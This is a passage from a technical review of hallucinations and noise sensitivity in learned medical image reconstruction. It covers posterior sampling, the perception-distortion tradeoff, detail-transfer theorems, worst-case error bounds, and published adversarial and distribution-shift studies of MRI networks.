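| 950 patients without it | 47.5 | 902.5 |

On average, the perfect sampler misses 47.5 of the 50 real lesions and adds false ones to the images of 47.5 healthy patients. It is therefore wrong for 95 patients, compared with 50 if the method always returned the flat image. About 50 of the sampler's images show a lesion, and 95% of those lesions are false. Each false lesion has full contrast and looks exactly like a real one, and every image has a residual of zero.

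More generally, if the posterior probability of a lesion is p, a single draw is wrong with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p is 0.5 and 2% when p is 0.99, so errors become rarer as the measurements provide stronger evidence for or against a lesion.

The hallucinations arise when someone keeps one draw and presents it as the reconstruction, not from a fault in the posterior. A hundred draws for one patient would show the lesion about five times, which is the correct probability, and that spread can warn a reader that the detail is uncertain. *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (2025) argues for sampling because a single best estimate can't show how the possibilities vary.

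### Why realism costs accuracy

The sampler's images look better than the squared-error network's (4.85, 5.15) but are less accurate on average. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that this kind of conflict arises whenever the measurements don't fully determine the image.

They define distortion as the average difference between the reconstruction and the true image, by squared error or any other measure. Realism is a separate matter. It depends on how far the whole collection of reconstructions differs statistically from the collection of real images, regardless of which reconstruction belongs to which object. For a permitted distortion D, the best achievable realism is

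P(D) = min d(p_real, p_reconstructed), with average distortion at most D

where d is a distance between the two collections, and zero means perfect realism. Blau and Michaeli proved that P(D) can only fall or stay level as D rises. For most standard distances it is also convex, so the exchange is harshest at the two ends. The last small gain in accuracy costs a lot of realism, and the last small gain in realism costs a lot of accuracy.

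One natural choice of d gives the success rate of the best possible observer, who sees an image that is equally likely to be real or reconstructed and has to guess which it is. A rate of 50% is no better than tossing a coin. The two-pixel population gives these values:

| Output for a reading of 5 | Average squared error | Best observer's success |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, (4.85, 5.15) | 0.855 | 100% |
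| Flat image every time | 0.900 | 52.5% |
| One draw from the posterior | 1.710 | 50% |

Replacing the posterior mean with the flat image achieves nearly all the gain in realism and adds very little error. Closing the remaining gap in realism, 2.5 percentage points, almost doubles the error, because the only way to do it is to add lesions to the images of randomly chosen patients.

The draw's mean squared error is always exactly twice that of the posterior mean. The true image and the draw vary independently around the posterior mean by the same average amount, so the average squared difference between them is twice that between the true image and the posterior mean. Blau and Michaeli used this to show that perfect realism never requires more than doubling the squared error, which lowers PSNR by 3 dB. In some problems the increase can be smaller.

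They also plotted 16 super-resolution algorithms by accuracy and realism, scoring realism with an automatic measure. No algorithm was best at both. The most realistic algorithms had close to twice the squared error of the most accurate, about what the theory predicts for a perfect sampler. When they trained a denoiser for handwritten digits and gave realism more and more weight, its output changed gradually from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate.

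The theorem concerns the limit of what is achievable, so a poor method can still improve in both realism and accuracy. But realism by itself is no evidence of accuracy. As Blau and Michaeli point out, an algorithm that ignored its input and returned real images at random would achieve perfect realism. A generative model can make a scan look sharp and natural without drawing that detail from the patient's data, so appearance alone is not a reason for a doctor to trust the scan more.

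### Tumours that came from the training mix

Realism also depends on which real images a network has to match. Cohen, Luck and Honari gave an early demonstration of this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018). They trained networks to turn FLAIR brain MRI images into T1 images, which have different contrast, using slices from a public set of synthetic scans.

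One of the networks Cohen and colleagues used was a CycleGAN, which learns from two unpaired collections of images. A second network checks whether its output could belong to the target collection. The researchers kept the FLAIR collection at half healthy slices and half slices with tumours, and varied the share of slices with tumours in the T1 collection from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. They then translated 300 new slices and used a separate network, rather than a doctor, to detect whether each result contained a tumour.

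The share of translated images with tumours rose with the share in the T1 training images. A CycleGAN whose T1 training images were all healthy removed tumours from images of patients who had them. One whose T1 training images all showed tumours added them to healthy brains, because it had to make a half-healthy group of patients look like a group in which everyone was ill.

Two other designs in the experiment were trained on matching pairs of FLAIR and T1 slices. A conditional GAN, whose judging network also receives the source image, gave steadier results, though its pixel errors still changed with the training mix. A network trained only to minimise absolute pixel error was affected least, and failed mainly when its training data contained no tumours.

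Cohen and colleagues rightly called their main example a caricature, since the mixes were extreme and the network that stood in for a doctor was right only 80% of the time. Image translation also lacks the forward model that a reconstruction method can use to keep its image close to the measurements. Staying close to the measurements helps preserve a tumour that the scan recorded clearly, but not a faint one that lies mostly in the null space. Cohen and colleagues advised doctors not to interpret translated images directly. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests adding a penalty for errors inside marked tumour regions, which can help only with features that someone has already marked.

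### A sampler designed to hallucinate less

Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, trace one source of false content in diffusion sampling to the reverse step, where the learned prior proposes a change before the sampler corrects it to fit the measurements. This correction has little effect on details that the measurements barely constrain.

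They distinguish two kinds of hallucination. Type-I hallucinations are visible artefacts, which a viewer can often recognise from the reconstruction alone. Type-II hallucinations are plausible details that disagree with the true image, so a viewer needs the true image to find them. In the two-pixel example, (8,2) would be Type-I because no real object looks like it. An invented lesion would be Type-II. The definition of hallucination covers content the method adds or amplifies, so a lesion it erased would probably not count.

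Their modification, called Robust Prior Update (RPU), tests how stable each proposal is. The sampler first works out which way the prior would move the current image x. It then takes a short trip in the opposite direction, to a nearby image x̃, and asks the model for a proposal p(x̃) from there. Finally, it applies the resulting change to the original x:

x′ = x + (p(x̃) − x̃)

The intention is a more cautious change. The usual DPS correction follows, with a denoised estimate that also uses the network's output at x̃.

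Jin and colleagues compared RPU with plain DPS on 1,000 photographs per task. In one task, a square mask hid about a quarter of a face. The others used blurred images of faces or, from the ImageNet collection, of many kinds of object. Three readers compared the two reconstructions of each image, and the table counts the images on which a majority preferred one method:

| Task | PSNR, DPS → RPU | Without the original: RPU / DPS / tie | With the original: RPU / DPS / tie |
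|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, masked square | 19.72 → 20.40 dB | 68 / 6 / 926 | 102 / 10 / 888 |
| Faces, Gaussian blur | 17.71 → 17.84 dB | 7 / 6 / 987 | 25 / 4 / 971 |
| Faces, motion blur | 18.56 → 18.69 dB | 2 / 4 / 994 | 23 / 5 / 972 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian blur | 20.41 → 20.51 dB | no result given | 8 / 3 / 989 |

The effect is clearest for the masked faces, where the prior has the most to fill in. Without seeing the original, readers chose RPU in 92% of the masked-face cases they decided, but they decided only 74 of 1,000. On the blurred faces, they saw almost no difference without the original. When they could see the original, about 97% of the images were still ties, but RPU led by 48 to 9 among the rest. This fits the idea of Type-II hallucinations, although the readers judged overall likeness and did not count false details. The ImageNet result could easily be due to chance.

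RPU also made the face reconstructions less realistic as a group. Their FID, a standard measure of distance from the statistics of real images (lower is better), rose from 45.4 to 50.4 for the masked faces and also rose for the blurred ones. Blau and Michaeli describe this tradeoff, in which accuracy improves but realism declines.

Jin and colleagues tested the method only within DPS and only on photographs, so its effect on medical scans is unknown. The method also doesn't identify which reconstructions contain hallucinations, and no change to the prior step can add information to the measurements. In the two-pixel example, a more cautious sampler might return the flat image more often and invent fewer lesions, but it would then show even fewer of the real ones.

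## Details that the measurements cannot settle

Jin and colleagues define a hallucination as content that a sampler adds or amplifies. Other researchers define the term differently, so an image that counts as a hallucination in one paper may not count as one in another.

### Competing definitions

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020) note in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* that, in super-resolution, a hallucinated feature can simply be one that is absent from the coarse input image. This definition depends only on where a detail came from, so a window that the network adds in the correct position is still hallucinated.

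In their work on tomography, which includes CT, Bhadra and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean false structure that comes from the prior. A streak from a metal implant is also false, but it doesn't count as a hallucination because it comes from bad readings.

Neither definition clearly covers a lesion that disappears from the image. Radiologists need a definition that does, because a missed tumour can harm a patient as much as an invented one. Gottschling and colleagues consider both false positives, which are details the object doesn't have, and false negatives, which are real details that the method loses.

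The two-pixel example separates the three definitions. Every patient gives a reading of 5, and the method returns either the flat image (5,5) or the lesion image (2,8):

| Patient and image | Feature absent from the measured image | False structure from the prior | Detail wrongly added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with the lesion, image shows it | Yes | No | No |
| Healthy patient, image shows a lesion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
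| Patient with the lesion, image is flat | No | No | Yes |

In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) doubt that any single definition of hallucination will suit every use. For example, a feature that doesn't strictly fit the data may help with a diagnosis but be unacceptable to someone measuring a quantity from the image.

### The measured part and the null-space part

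To see what the prior contributed, Bhadra and colleagues split each image into two parts:

x = A⁺Ax + (x − A⁺Ax)

A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. Of the images that fit a set of readings as closely as possible, it gives the one with the smallest sum of squared pixel values. The first term is therefore the part of x that the instrument can measure, and the second is the part in the null space. In the two-pixel example, A⁺ turns a reading of 5 into (5,5). The lesion image (2,8) splits into a measured part (5,5) and a null-space part (−3,3).

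They then make two hallucination maps, one for each part. Suppose the sensor reads 5 and a network returns (4,7). The measured part of this image is (5.5,5.5), while the data alone give (5,5). The first map is the difference, (0.5,0.5), which anyone with the readings and the forward model can calculate.

The second map is the null-space part of the reconstruction, (−1.5,1.5) here, minus the null-space part of the true object. If the patient is healthy, the true null-space part is (0,0), and the map is (−1.5,1.5), a false lesion at half strength. If the patient has the lesion, the map is (1.5,−1.5), because the reconstruction is missing half of the real lesion. The reading and the reconstruction are the same in both cases, but the maps have opposite signs.

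This is why the second map needs a reference image. Researchers have one in a simulation, or when they delete lines from a full MRI scan, but a hospital doesn't have one for a patient who had only the fast scan. So the map is useful for studying a method but of little help in checking an individual result.

Real instruments also record some patterns so weakly that noise hides them, as with the second sensor in the first section, whose readings for the flat object and the lesion differ by only 0.03. Bhadra and colleagues include very weakly measured patterns in a generalised null space. Someone has to choose the threshold, so which patterns fall in this space depends partly on judgement.

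### When accuracy on one image causes errors on another

In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling and colleagues prove that if a method recovers one image better than the measurements justify, it can wrongly transfer details from that image to others. The "kernel" in the title is another name for the null space.

Suppose a method uses a single sensor and always returns the same image for the same reading. If it reconstructs the lesion (2,8) perfectly, it must return (2,8) for every reading of 5, including those from healthy patients. If it reconstructs the flat image perfectly instead, it erases the lesion from the images of patients who have it.

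The second sensor appears to offer a way out, because the two objects now give different data. A method could be accurate on both, but only by reacting strongly to tiny changes. Suppose it recovers x and x′ with an error of at most δ each. Its two outputs must then be at least ||x − x′|| − 2δ apart, so somewhere between the two sets of readings it magnifies changes in the data by at least

(||x − x′|| − 2δ) / ||Ax − Ax′||

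The flat object and the lesion are √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 apart, and their readings differ by 0.03. A method that recovers both exactly must magnify differences in the readings by a factor of at least 141. If an error of 0.5 is allowed on each object, the factor is still at least 108.

Making a method more stable can make it less accurate. If an engineer limits the magnification to 10, the two outputs can't be more than 0.3 apart, so the method must have an error of at least 1.97 on one of the objects. Gottschling and colleagues show that the best compromise between accuracy and stability is generally difficult to find, and that for some problems it may be impossible to construct an optimal method.

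They also show that these errors, where they occur, are not rare. A method that goes wrong for one set of readings usually goes wrong for similar readings too, so ordinary noise can be enough to cause the error. Standard training may even encourage such errors, since the loss rewards accuracy on every training image, whether or not the measurements can distinguish that image from others.

The theorems also apply to methods without neural networks. Candes and colleagues recovered a test drawing exactly with total variation. Adding a pattern made only of unmeasured frequencies to that drawing would not change the data, so the method would still return the original drawing, without the pattern.

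In practice, that loss matters only if the instrument might encounter the drawing with the added pattern. A theory of harmful hallucinations therefore has to specify which images are possible.

### A lower limit on the worst error

Iagaru and colleagues start with a set M of possible images and assume that the noise is always smaller than some level ε. Two objects can be confused if both could have produced the same measurement y. The worst-case kernel size is the greatest distance between two such objects:

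K = sup ||x − x′||, over all x and x′ in M that could produce the same y

(Sup is short for supremum, which is the maximum whenever one exists.) K is also the diameter of the widest feasible set, meaning the distance between its two most different images.

No method can have a worst-case error below K/2. To see why, suppose x and x′ could both have produced y, and let z be the image that the method returns. Going from x to x′ by way of z can't be shorter than going directly:

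||x − x′|| ≤ ||x − z|| + ||z − x′||

The two errors on the right therefore add up to at least the distance between the objects, so one of them must be at least half that distance. The argument doesn't depend on how the method works, whether its output looks realistic or whether it fits the data. Iagaru and colleagues take the bound from a 2023 paper by Gottschling, Campodonico, Antun and Hansen, who also proved that no higher bound holds in general.

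In the original two-pixel example, with one sensor and negligible noise, K is 4.24. Whatever method a hospital uses, it will have an error of at least 2.12 on one of the two objects:

| Image returned for a reading of 5 | Error if the patient is healthy | Error if the patient has the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, (3.5, 6.5) | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Posterior mean, (4.85, 5.15) | 0.21 | 4.03 |
| Flat image, (5, 5) | 0 | 4.24 |
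| Lesion image, (2, 8) | 4.24 | 0 |

The midpoint reaches the lower limit, but it resembles neither object and shows a half-strength lesion in every patient. Its average squared error is 4.5, more than five times the posterior mean's 0.855. The posterior mean has a low average error because it is nearly right for the 95% of patients who are healthy, but for a patient with the lesion it is almost as wrong as the flat image.

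So a method that produces realistic-looking images would not produce the image with the smallest worst-case error. Cohen et al. (2024), in *Looks Too Good to Be True*, prove a related tradeoff between uncertainty and the realism of restored images, and show that it leads to the tradeoff between realism and accuracy that Blau and Michaeli found.

### Why consistent methods transfer details

The bound guarantees a large error somewhere, but that error could be a blur that nobody would mistake for anatomy. To describe hallucinations, Iagaru and colleagues define detail transfer. Let x be the true image and d a detail, which may add something to x or take something away. A method transfers d to x at size η, for a given set of noise values, if it meets three conditions:

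- x + d is also in the set of possible images.
- For every noise value in the set, the output is within η of x + d and at least η from x.
- For at least one of these noise values, the output includes x + d exactly.

If the patient has the lesion (2,8) and the method returns (5,5), the method has transferred the detail (3,−3), which erases the lesion. The definition also covers methods that return several images for one measurement, but it requires all of them to be within η of the false image, so one odd sample among many good ones does not satisfy it.

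A data-consistent method can transfer only details that are nearly invisible in the measurements. Its output x + d and the true image x both fit the readings to within ε, so their noise-free readings differ by at most 2ε. With the second sensor, the lesion changes the readings by 0.03. A consistent method therefore can't confuse the two objects if the noise always stays below 0.01, but it can if the noise limit is 0.02.

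Iagaru and colleagues also turn the earlier result about excessive accuracy into an exact test. A consistent method with realistic output transfers d to x if and only if it is sufficiently accurate when x + d is the true image, for the corresponding noise. Here the error must be at most η, where η is no more than half the size of d, and at least one output must be exactly right. An engineer can therefore look for detail transfer by testing a method on a known image. Iagaru and colleagues use this to build procedures for checking individual reconstructions.

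Their next theorem shows that some detail transfer is inevitable when a method is consistent, its images are realistic and its outputs for a given measurement cluster tightly. The outputs all lie in the feasible set, which contains the realistic images that fit the data. If that set includes very different images, a tight cluster can't be close to all of them, so at least one possible object is far from everything the method returns. If that object is in the scanner, the method returns a different realistic image, and the difference between the two is a transferred detail.

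The theorem applies to every size η below half the diameter of the feasible set, provided the cluster is no wider than η. Iagaru and colleagues call such details small, but they are small relative to the feasible set and can still matter to the patient. In the two-pixel example, a consistent method that always returns the same realistic image must return either the flat image or the one with the lesion, so it either erases every lesion or adds one to every healthy patient's image.

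The posterior sampler in the previous section avoids this result if its user sees enough draws, because the draws include both images, which are 4.24 apart. The user loses this protection if the software shows only one draw. A method could also avoid the result by returning an unrealistic image such as the midpoint. Otherwise, the feasible set has to shrink, which usually means collecting more or better measurements.

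Making a method less sensitive to noise doesn't solve the problem. If, for every noise value allowed around a measurement, the method's realistic outputs stay within η of one image, it also transfers details of size η. Iagaru and colleagues conclude that adding noise to the training data, a common way to make networks more stable, does not protect against hallucinations. It may avoid some of them by lowering accuracy enough, which is a different kind of failure.

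The theory also shows that a consistent method whose outputs all belong to M can't transfer a detail larger than K. So if K is small, a hospital could rule out large hallucinations without knowing anything else about the network.

### Handwritten digits at three noise levels

Iagaru and colleagues illustrated the theory with MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. They blurred each 28 × 28 image and averaged blocks of pixels to get a 12 × 12 version, then trained a super-resolution network to recover the original. They trained the same network design three times, with noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 in the small images. The noise level is the typical length of the noise vector, which was negligible compared with the images.

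The training data contained no 1s, 3s or 4s. The researchers still treated these digits as possible images, because in practice a network will be used on objects that were missing from its training data. They then counted, by eye, the hallucinations in each network's reconstructions of the first 100 test images.

Without noise, the network reconstructed images almost perfectly and did not hallucinate, even on digits it had never seen. With noise of 0.3 it hallucinated on some images, and at 0.6 it did so more often and more severely. These results agree with K, which the researchers calculated from the full training collection, including the withheld digits. No two digits in the collection have the same small version, so K is zero without noise. The closest small versions are about 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so noise of 0.3 or 0.6 is enough to make some of them indistinguishable.

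In one case, the network trained at 0.6 turned a 4 into a 9. The researchers shrank this 9, added noise to it in 50 different ways and ran the network on each noisy version. Every result was closer to the 9 than to the original 4. So the network reconstructs the 9 fairly accurately, but it also produces that 9 from a 4 whose shrunken version looks nearly the same.

They also calculated the range of sizes η at which each example met their definition, using the average difference per pixel in the region where the two images disagreed. For the 4 that became a 9, the range was 0.70 to 0.90. For a 7 that the network reconstructed correctly, it was 0.17 to 0.37. The definition therefore also covers small differences between two acceptable 7s, so someone has to decide how large a difference must be to count as a hallucination. The change from 4 to 9 also falls outside the exact test described above,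 which requires η to be at most half the size of the detail, or 0.45 here.

The results fit the theory but are a weak test of it, because almost any account of image reconstruction would predict more mistakes from noisier data. The researchers trained one network at each noise level and judged only 100 images, some of which they found ambiguous. Withholding three digits also makes the errors harder to interpret, since a network trained without 4s may be more likely to produce a 9 instead. The noiseless network succeeded, so the missing training examples alone don't explain the errors, but they may have made the effect of noise worse.

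That network isn't a good template for real scanners either, because it separates digits by differences that even slight noise would hide. Theorems by Gottschling and colleagues suggest that this kind of accuracy comes with high sensitivity to noise.

### How far the assumptions hold

The lower limit of K/2 applies to every method, but the results on detail transfer and the upper limit of K require further conditions. The first is that the output is realistic, which is often not true of networks trained on squared error. The posterior mean almost erases the lesion, but this doesn't count as detail transfer because no possible object looks like the posterior mean. The definition of detail transfer was designed for convincing false images, so it misses one of the simplest ways to lose a lesion. In the satellite test by Iagaru and colleagues, the network's errors were close to the lower limit,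 which suggests that it too was returning something near the middle of the feasible set rather than a sharp image.

Generative models come closer to realistic output, but nobody has a general way to prove that an image belongs to M. In their larger tests, Iagaru and colleagues checked a sample of reconstructions by eye. They note that existing guarantees for recognising unrealistic output cover only particular network designs, inputs or kinds of problem.

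Data consistency is easier to check, since the check needs only the measurements, the forward model and an estimate of the noise, but U-Nets and many unrolled networks don't guarantee it. When a reconstruction is inconsistent with the measurements, the upper limit no longer applies, and the network can hallucinate details larger than K.

The assumption of bounded noise causes a subtler problem, because engineers usually model scanner noise as Gaussian, which has no maximum size. Under that model, any object could produce any measurement, and K would be the distance between the two most different images in M. To get a useful value of K, someone has to choose a cut-off and accept that the noise will occasionally exceed it. The digit experiment involved such a choice because its noise levels were averages rather than limits.

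The choice of noise level can change K a great deal. With two sensors, the readings of the flat object and the lesion are 0.03 apart. If the noise always stays below 0.015, no measurement could have come from both objects, so K is zero. Just above that level, K jumps to 4.24. For accelerated MRI, Iagaru and colleagues say that the relevant noise level is unknown.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the set of possible images, M, is known. In practice, a collection of examples usually stands in for M, and the calculation finds the most different pair in it that could share a measurement. If the examples are all possible objects, this gives a lower bound on K, but not an upper bound, because the collection may be missing an object that would make K larger. Iagaru and colleagues prove that the estimated diameters approach the true ones as the number of examples grows without limit, provided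 that sampling can reach every part of M.

For rare diseases, that could require a very large collection. In the two-pixel population, a random sample of 20 objects has a 36% chance of containing no lesion, and the estimate of K would then be zero. If a lesion occurs in one patient in 10,000, even a collection of 1,000 patients has a 90% chance of including no one with the lesion.

K also does not depend on how likely each object is. It is 4.24 whether the lesion affects half of all patients or one in a million, so a single unusual but possible object can make a method's guarantee look very poor. Leaving that object out of M improves the number but does not help a patient who has the lesion.

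## Sensitivity to noise, new patients and new scanners

A worst-case limit such as K/2 covers the least favourable object and noise, however unlikely they are. A hospital also needs to know how often its own network will fail, which depends on the cause of the failure.

One possible cause of error is a worst-case perturbation, a small change to the measurements found by searching for the most damaging one. Machine-learning researchers call such changes adversarial, although deliberate attacks on MRI scanners are rare. Ordinary noise and patient motion also change the measurements, but they aren't chosen to do damage. Distribution shift, a difference between the images or scanners in a network's training data and those it is used on, can cause errors even when the measurements are perfect. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from treating evidence about one of these causes as evidence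 about another.

### Six networks and a search for bad noise

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, started the debate. They took six published networks, four for MRI and two for CT. For most of their searches they looked for a perturbation r of the image x that keeps ||r|| small but makes this change in the network's output f large:

||f(Ax + Ar) − f(Ax)||

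The computer improves r step by step, much as training improves a network's parameters.

In Deep MRI, a network for heart scans, the smallest of three perturbations was invisible in the original image but produced false features that a clinician could not easily dismiss. The largest made the reconstruction almost unrecognisable. The 2017 variational network of Hammernik and colleagues also produced misleading artefacts. AUTOMAP, which learns the whole step from k-space to image, lost a faint heart symbol that the researchers had added to a brain image. The rest of the reconstruction only looked noisy, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

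Antun and colleagues also added card symbols and lettering to images, without searching for the positions or shapes that would cause the worst errors. A CT network trained only on drawings of ellipses lost all of these details, and an MRI network called DAGAN blurred them badly. Deep MRI kept them clear, although its training images contained nothing similar. Resisting tiny perturbations and keeping small details are therefore different abilities, and the networks that did very well at one tended to do badly at the other.

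In a third test, the researchers gave the networks more samples than they had been designed for. Image quality fell for DAGAN and both CT networks, levelled off for the variational network and improved only for Deep MRI. AUTOMAP was left out because it accepts only a fixed number of samples. A likely reason for these results is that extra samples change the artefacts in the rough first image, and a network that has learned to remove one pattern of artefacts may mishandle another. This is distribution shift rather than sensitivity to noise. It matters because some scanners let staff change the acceleration for each scan, and those staff would expect a slower scan, which collects more samples, to give a better picture.

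Compressed-sensing methods barely reacted to the same perturbations, and Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning typically makes reconstruction unstable. But they had searched for perturbations that would harm the networks, not for ones that would harm compressed sensing.

### The same search against older methods

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, attacked both sides. They trained more than 25 networks and searched for the worst noise separately for each network and for total variation. They also tried random noise of the same overall size. The table gives some of their average errors, as a percentage of the size of the true image:

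| Test and method | No noise | Random noise | Worst noise found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knees, 2.5% noise: total variation | 8.39 | 8.65 | 12.96 |
| Knees, 2.5% noise: U-Net | 8.18 | 8.27 | 9.84 |
| Knees, 2.5% noise: unrolled network | 7.08 | 7.22 | 9.20 |
| Ellipses, 8% noise: total variation | 0.44 | 5.52 | 20.72 |
| Ellipses, 8% noise: U-Net | 2.94 | 3.72 | 20.41 |
| Ellipses, 8% noise: unrolled network | 1.45 | 2.50 | 18.98 |

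On the knee images, the networks were more accurate than total variation and lost less accuracy under the worst noise. On the ellipse images, which suit total variation well, all three methods had large errors, roughly two and a half times the noise level, but none of them failed completely.

Genzel and colleagues attribute much of the robustness to jittering, which means adding fresh random noise to the measurements each time the network sees a training example. Jittering is especially important because fast scans are usually simulated by keeping only some of the k-space lines from a full scan. The reference image comes from the same full scan and shares the same noise, so the network trains on data that seem to be noise-free. In a test on handwritten digits, an unrolled network trained without jittering broke down at about 15% searched-for noise, while the same design trained with jittering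 did not.

But jittering can't be the whole explanation, because AUTOMAP was also trained with added noise and still lost the heart symbol. Jittering also doesn't determine what lies in the null space, so it doesn't prevent hallucinations in general, as Iagaru and colleagues found.

The sampling pattern also affects sensitivity to noise. Genzel and colleagues' main knee test used radial lines covering about 17% of k-space. When they switched to the parallel lines of the fastMRI challenge, which covered more of k-space (about 23%), both the network and total variation resisted adversarial noise less well and produced images with line-shaped artefacts.

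*Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) repeated the comparison on ten knee scans at fourfold acceleration. It tested a U-Net, the end-to-end variational network, compressed sensing based on sparsity, and ConvDecoder, a network that uses no training data and is fitted to each scan separately. All four were sensitive to perturbations designed for them. A perturbation designed for the U-Net had only a mild effect on compressed sensing, and vice versa, which explains why compressed sensing did so well in the earlier study. Darestani and colleagues decline to rank the methods, because a search can find the worst perturbation for one method and miss it for another.

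Even parallel imaging, which hospitals use routinely, has this weakness. In *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) changed each pixel of a zero-filled image by at most 1/255 of the image's largest value. Two standard parallel-imaging methods and a multi-coil compressed-sensing method then failed visibly at fourfold acceleration. In an unrolled network, one data-consistency step visibly degraded the perturbed image, while one learned correction hardly changed it. The coils supply nearly identical equations, like the two sensors with weights 0.50 and 0.51, so solving them magnifies small errors. Zhang and colleagues show only example images, but these suggest that part of the problem comes from the measurements rather than from deep learning.

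A later review by Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, finds no conclusive evidence that learned methods are more sensitive to worst-case perturbations than classical ones. Antun and colleagues were right that tiny changes can ruin a network's output, but their claim that networks are more sensitive than classical methods is much less well supported.

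### Perturbations aimed at a diagnosis

Genzel and colleagues reported that noise designed to cause large errors left the medically important centre of the knee largely intact. Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*. Earlier searches for such noise had maximised the error over the whole image, so the team instead targeted regions that radiologists had marked as abnormal. They used fastMRI knee scans and smaller versions of the U-Net and the end-to-end variational network.

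In one case at eightfold acceleration, the full scan showed a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament. With 2% noise added, similar in size to the scanner's own, the U-Net image suggested an acute injury and the variational network's image suggested an old tear. The two networks lost quality at similar rates as the noise grew, even though only the variational network checks its image against the measurements during reconstruction. One senior radiologist made the clinical readings from selected examples, so they show that a dangerous change is possible but not how common it is.

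In February 2026, Buğday and colleagues attacked pretrained versions of the same two designs, using knee and brain scans from fastMRI. They tried to insert a false detail, a short white line in the middle of the image. Their search for a suitable perturbation ran for 150 steps and could change the real part of each k-space value by at most 0.000001. It rewarded a match to the white line and penalised changes elsewhere. The perturbation caused an average normalised error of only 0.01 to 0.02 in the zero-filled images, but the average change in the reconstructions ranged from 0.10 for the variational network on brains to 0.76 for the U-Net on brains.

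Buğday and colleagues don't report the percentage of scans in which the line appeared. They infer success from the final value of the search objective, which was almost always around 10⁻⁸ or less, but this value depends on the brightness scale. If the line's target brightness were 0.0001, an image with a black gap instead of the line would have an error of only 0.0001² = 10⁻⁸. The change of 0.76 also fits poorly with a search that supposedly left the rest of the image alone. The experiment is good evidence that small perturbations can badly distort these networks' images, but it doesn't show how often the search can insert a chosen detail.

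They also tested whether common quality scores could be used to detect the attack when no full scan is available. For each scan, they compared the network's image with a total-variation image made from the same measurements. The scores for clean and perturbed scans overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could reliably separate them. Some of this overlap may come from attacks that had little effect, which the study doesn't count separately. Even so, a hospital couldn't rely on this comparison to detect an attack.

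### Whether random noise would do the same

Buğday and colleagues conclude that hallucinations can easily arise in practice purely from noise, but their experiment doesn't test this. Each search starts from random noise within the same limit, so they could have compared the reconstruction from that starting noise with the one after 150 steps, but they report no such comparison.

Noise can be as strong as a worst-case perturbation and still be extremely unlikely to resemble it. Each scan in Genzel and colleagues' knee test has 17,178 complex samples, so its noise has 34,356 independent parts. Suppose a false lesion appears only if the noise contains a particular pattern with at least a tenth of the noise's total magnitude. Random noise typically contains any one pattern at 1/√34,356 of its total magnitude, or about 0.5%. A tenth is more than 18 standard deviations from zero, and the probability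 of reaching it is below 10⁻⁷⁰.

A network can have more than one dangerous pattern. If it has k independent ones, their typical combined share is √(k/34,356), which reaches a tenth when k is about 344. The risk from random noise therefore depends on the number of dangerous patterns, whereas a search for the worst case only has to find one.

Antun and colleagues argue that bad perturbations need not be rare. They added random noise, a quarter as large as the perturbation, to one of their Deep MRI examples, and the artefact remained. They infer that a region of bad perturbations surrounds the one they found, so the probability of landing in it is not zero. That is a fair inference, but the probability could still be extremely small. They acknowledge that it may be difficult to estimate, and that large statistical tests might show such artefacts to be infrequent.

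Direct tests of random noise are fairly reassuring. In the knee test, random noise raised the U-Net's error by 0.09 percentage points, while the worst noise found raised it by 1.66, about 18 times as much. The gap was similar for total variation. But the tests were small, and an average error may not reveal a small false feature. Even if 50 random draws produce no false lesion, the true rate could be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level.

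Patient motion deserves more concern than random noise because far fewer numbers describe it. Morshuis and colleagues tested knee rotations of up to 5 degrees in either direction, in steps of a tenth of a degree, which gave only 101 positions. Rotation did less damage than noise found by a deliberate search, but at −4.9 degrees a mildly sprained ligament looked fuzzy in one U-Net image, as if it might be torn. In that example, a range of angles lowered the image quality, not just a single one. A patient could easily lie at such an angle, so the worst case here is relevant to ordinary use.

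### New scanners and new populations

Distribution shift can increase errors even when the noise is normal. Suppose the squared-error network from the two-pixel example moves to a specialist clinic where half of the patients with a reading of 5 have the lesion. It still returns (4.85, 5.15), because the reading contains no information about the change in population. Its average squared error rises from 0.855 to 8.145. The best possible output for the new clinic, (3.5, 6.5), would have an average squared error of 4.5. Half of the increase therefore comes from the outdated prior, and the other half would affect any method because the new population is harder to reconstruct.

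A drop in quality at a new site can have the same two parts. Darestani and colleagues tuned or trained all their methods on fastMRI knees and tested them on 18 knee scans from a Stanford collection, which had much thinner slices (0.6 mm instead of 3 mm) and more noise. Every method got worse by a similar amount, including the sparsity method, which learns only a few settings from example images. This suggests that much of the loss came from harder scans rather than from a learned prior.

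The variational network was especially sensitive at first because the new scans used a different k-space grid. The researchers increased the resolution of its input before making the comparison. A hospital that missed such a mismatch would get the worse result seen before this adjustment.

The methods also lost similar amounts on average when Darestani and colleagues moved them from knees to brains and from brains to knees, but their errors differed in kind. On some brain images, the U-Net and the variational network trained on knees left ghosts from the skipped k-space lines, and ConvDecoder handled these ghosts better. Reconstructions in the 2020 fastMRI competition also showed visible artefacts after a change of scanner. Morshuis and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2019 competition in which networks did worse on scans noisier than their training data.

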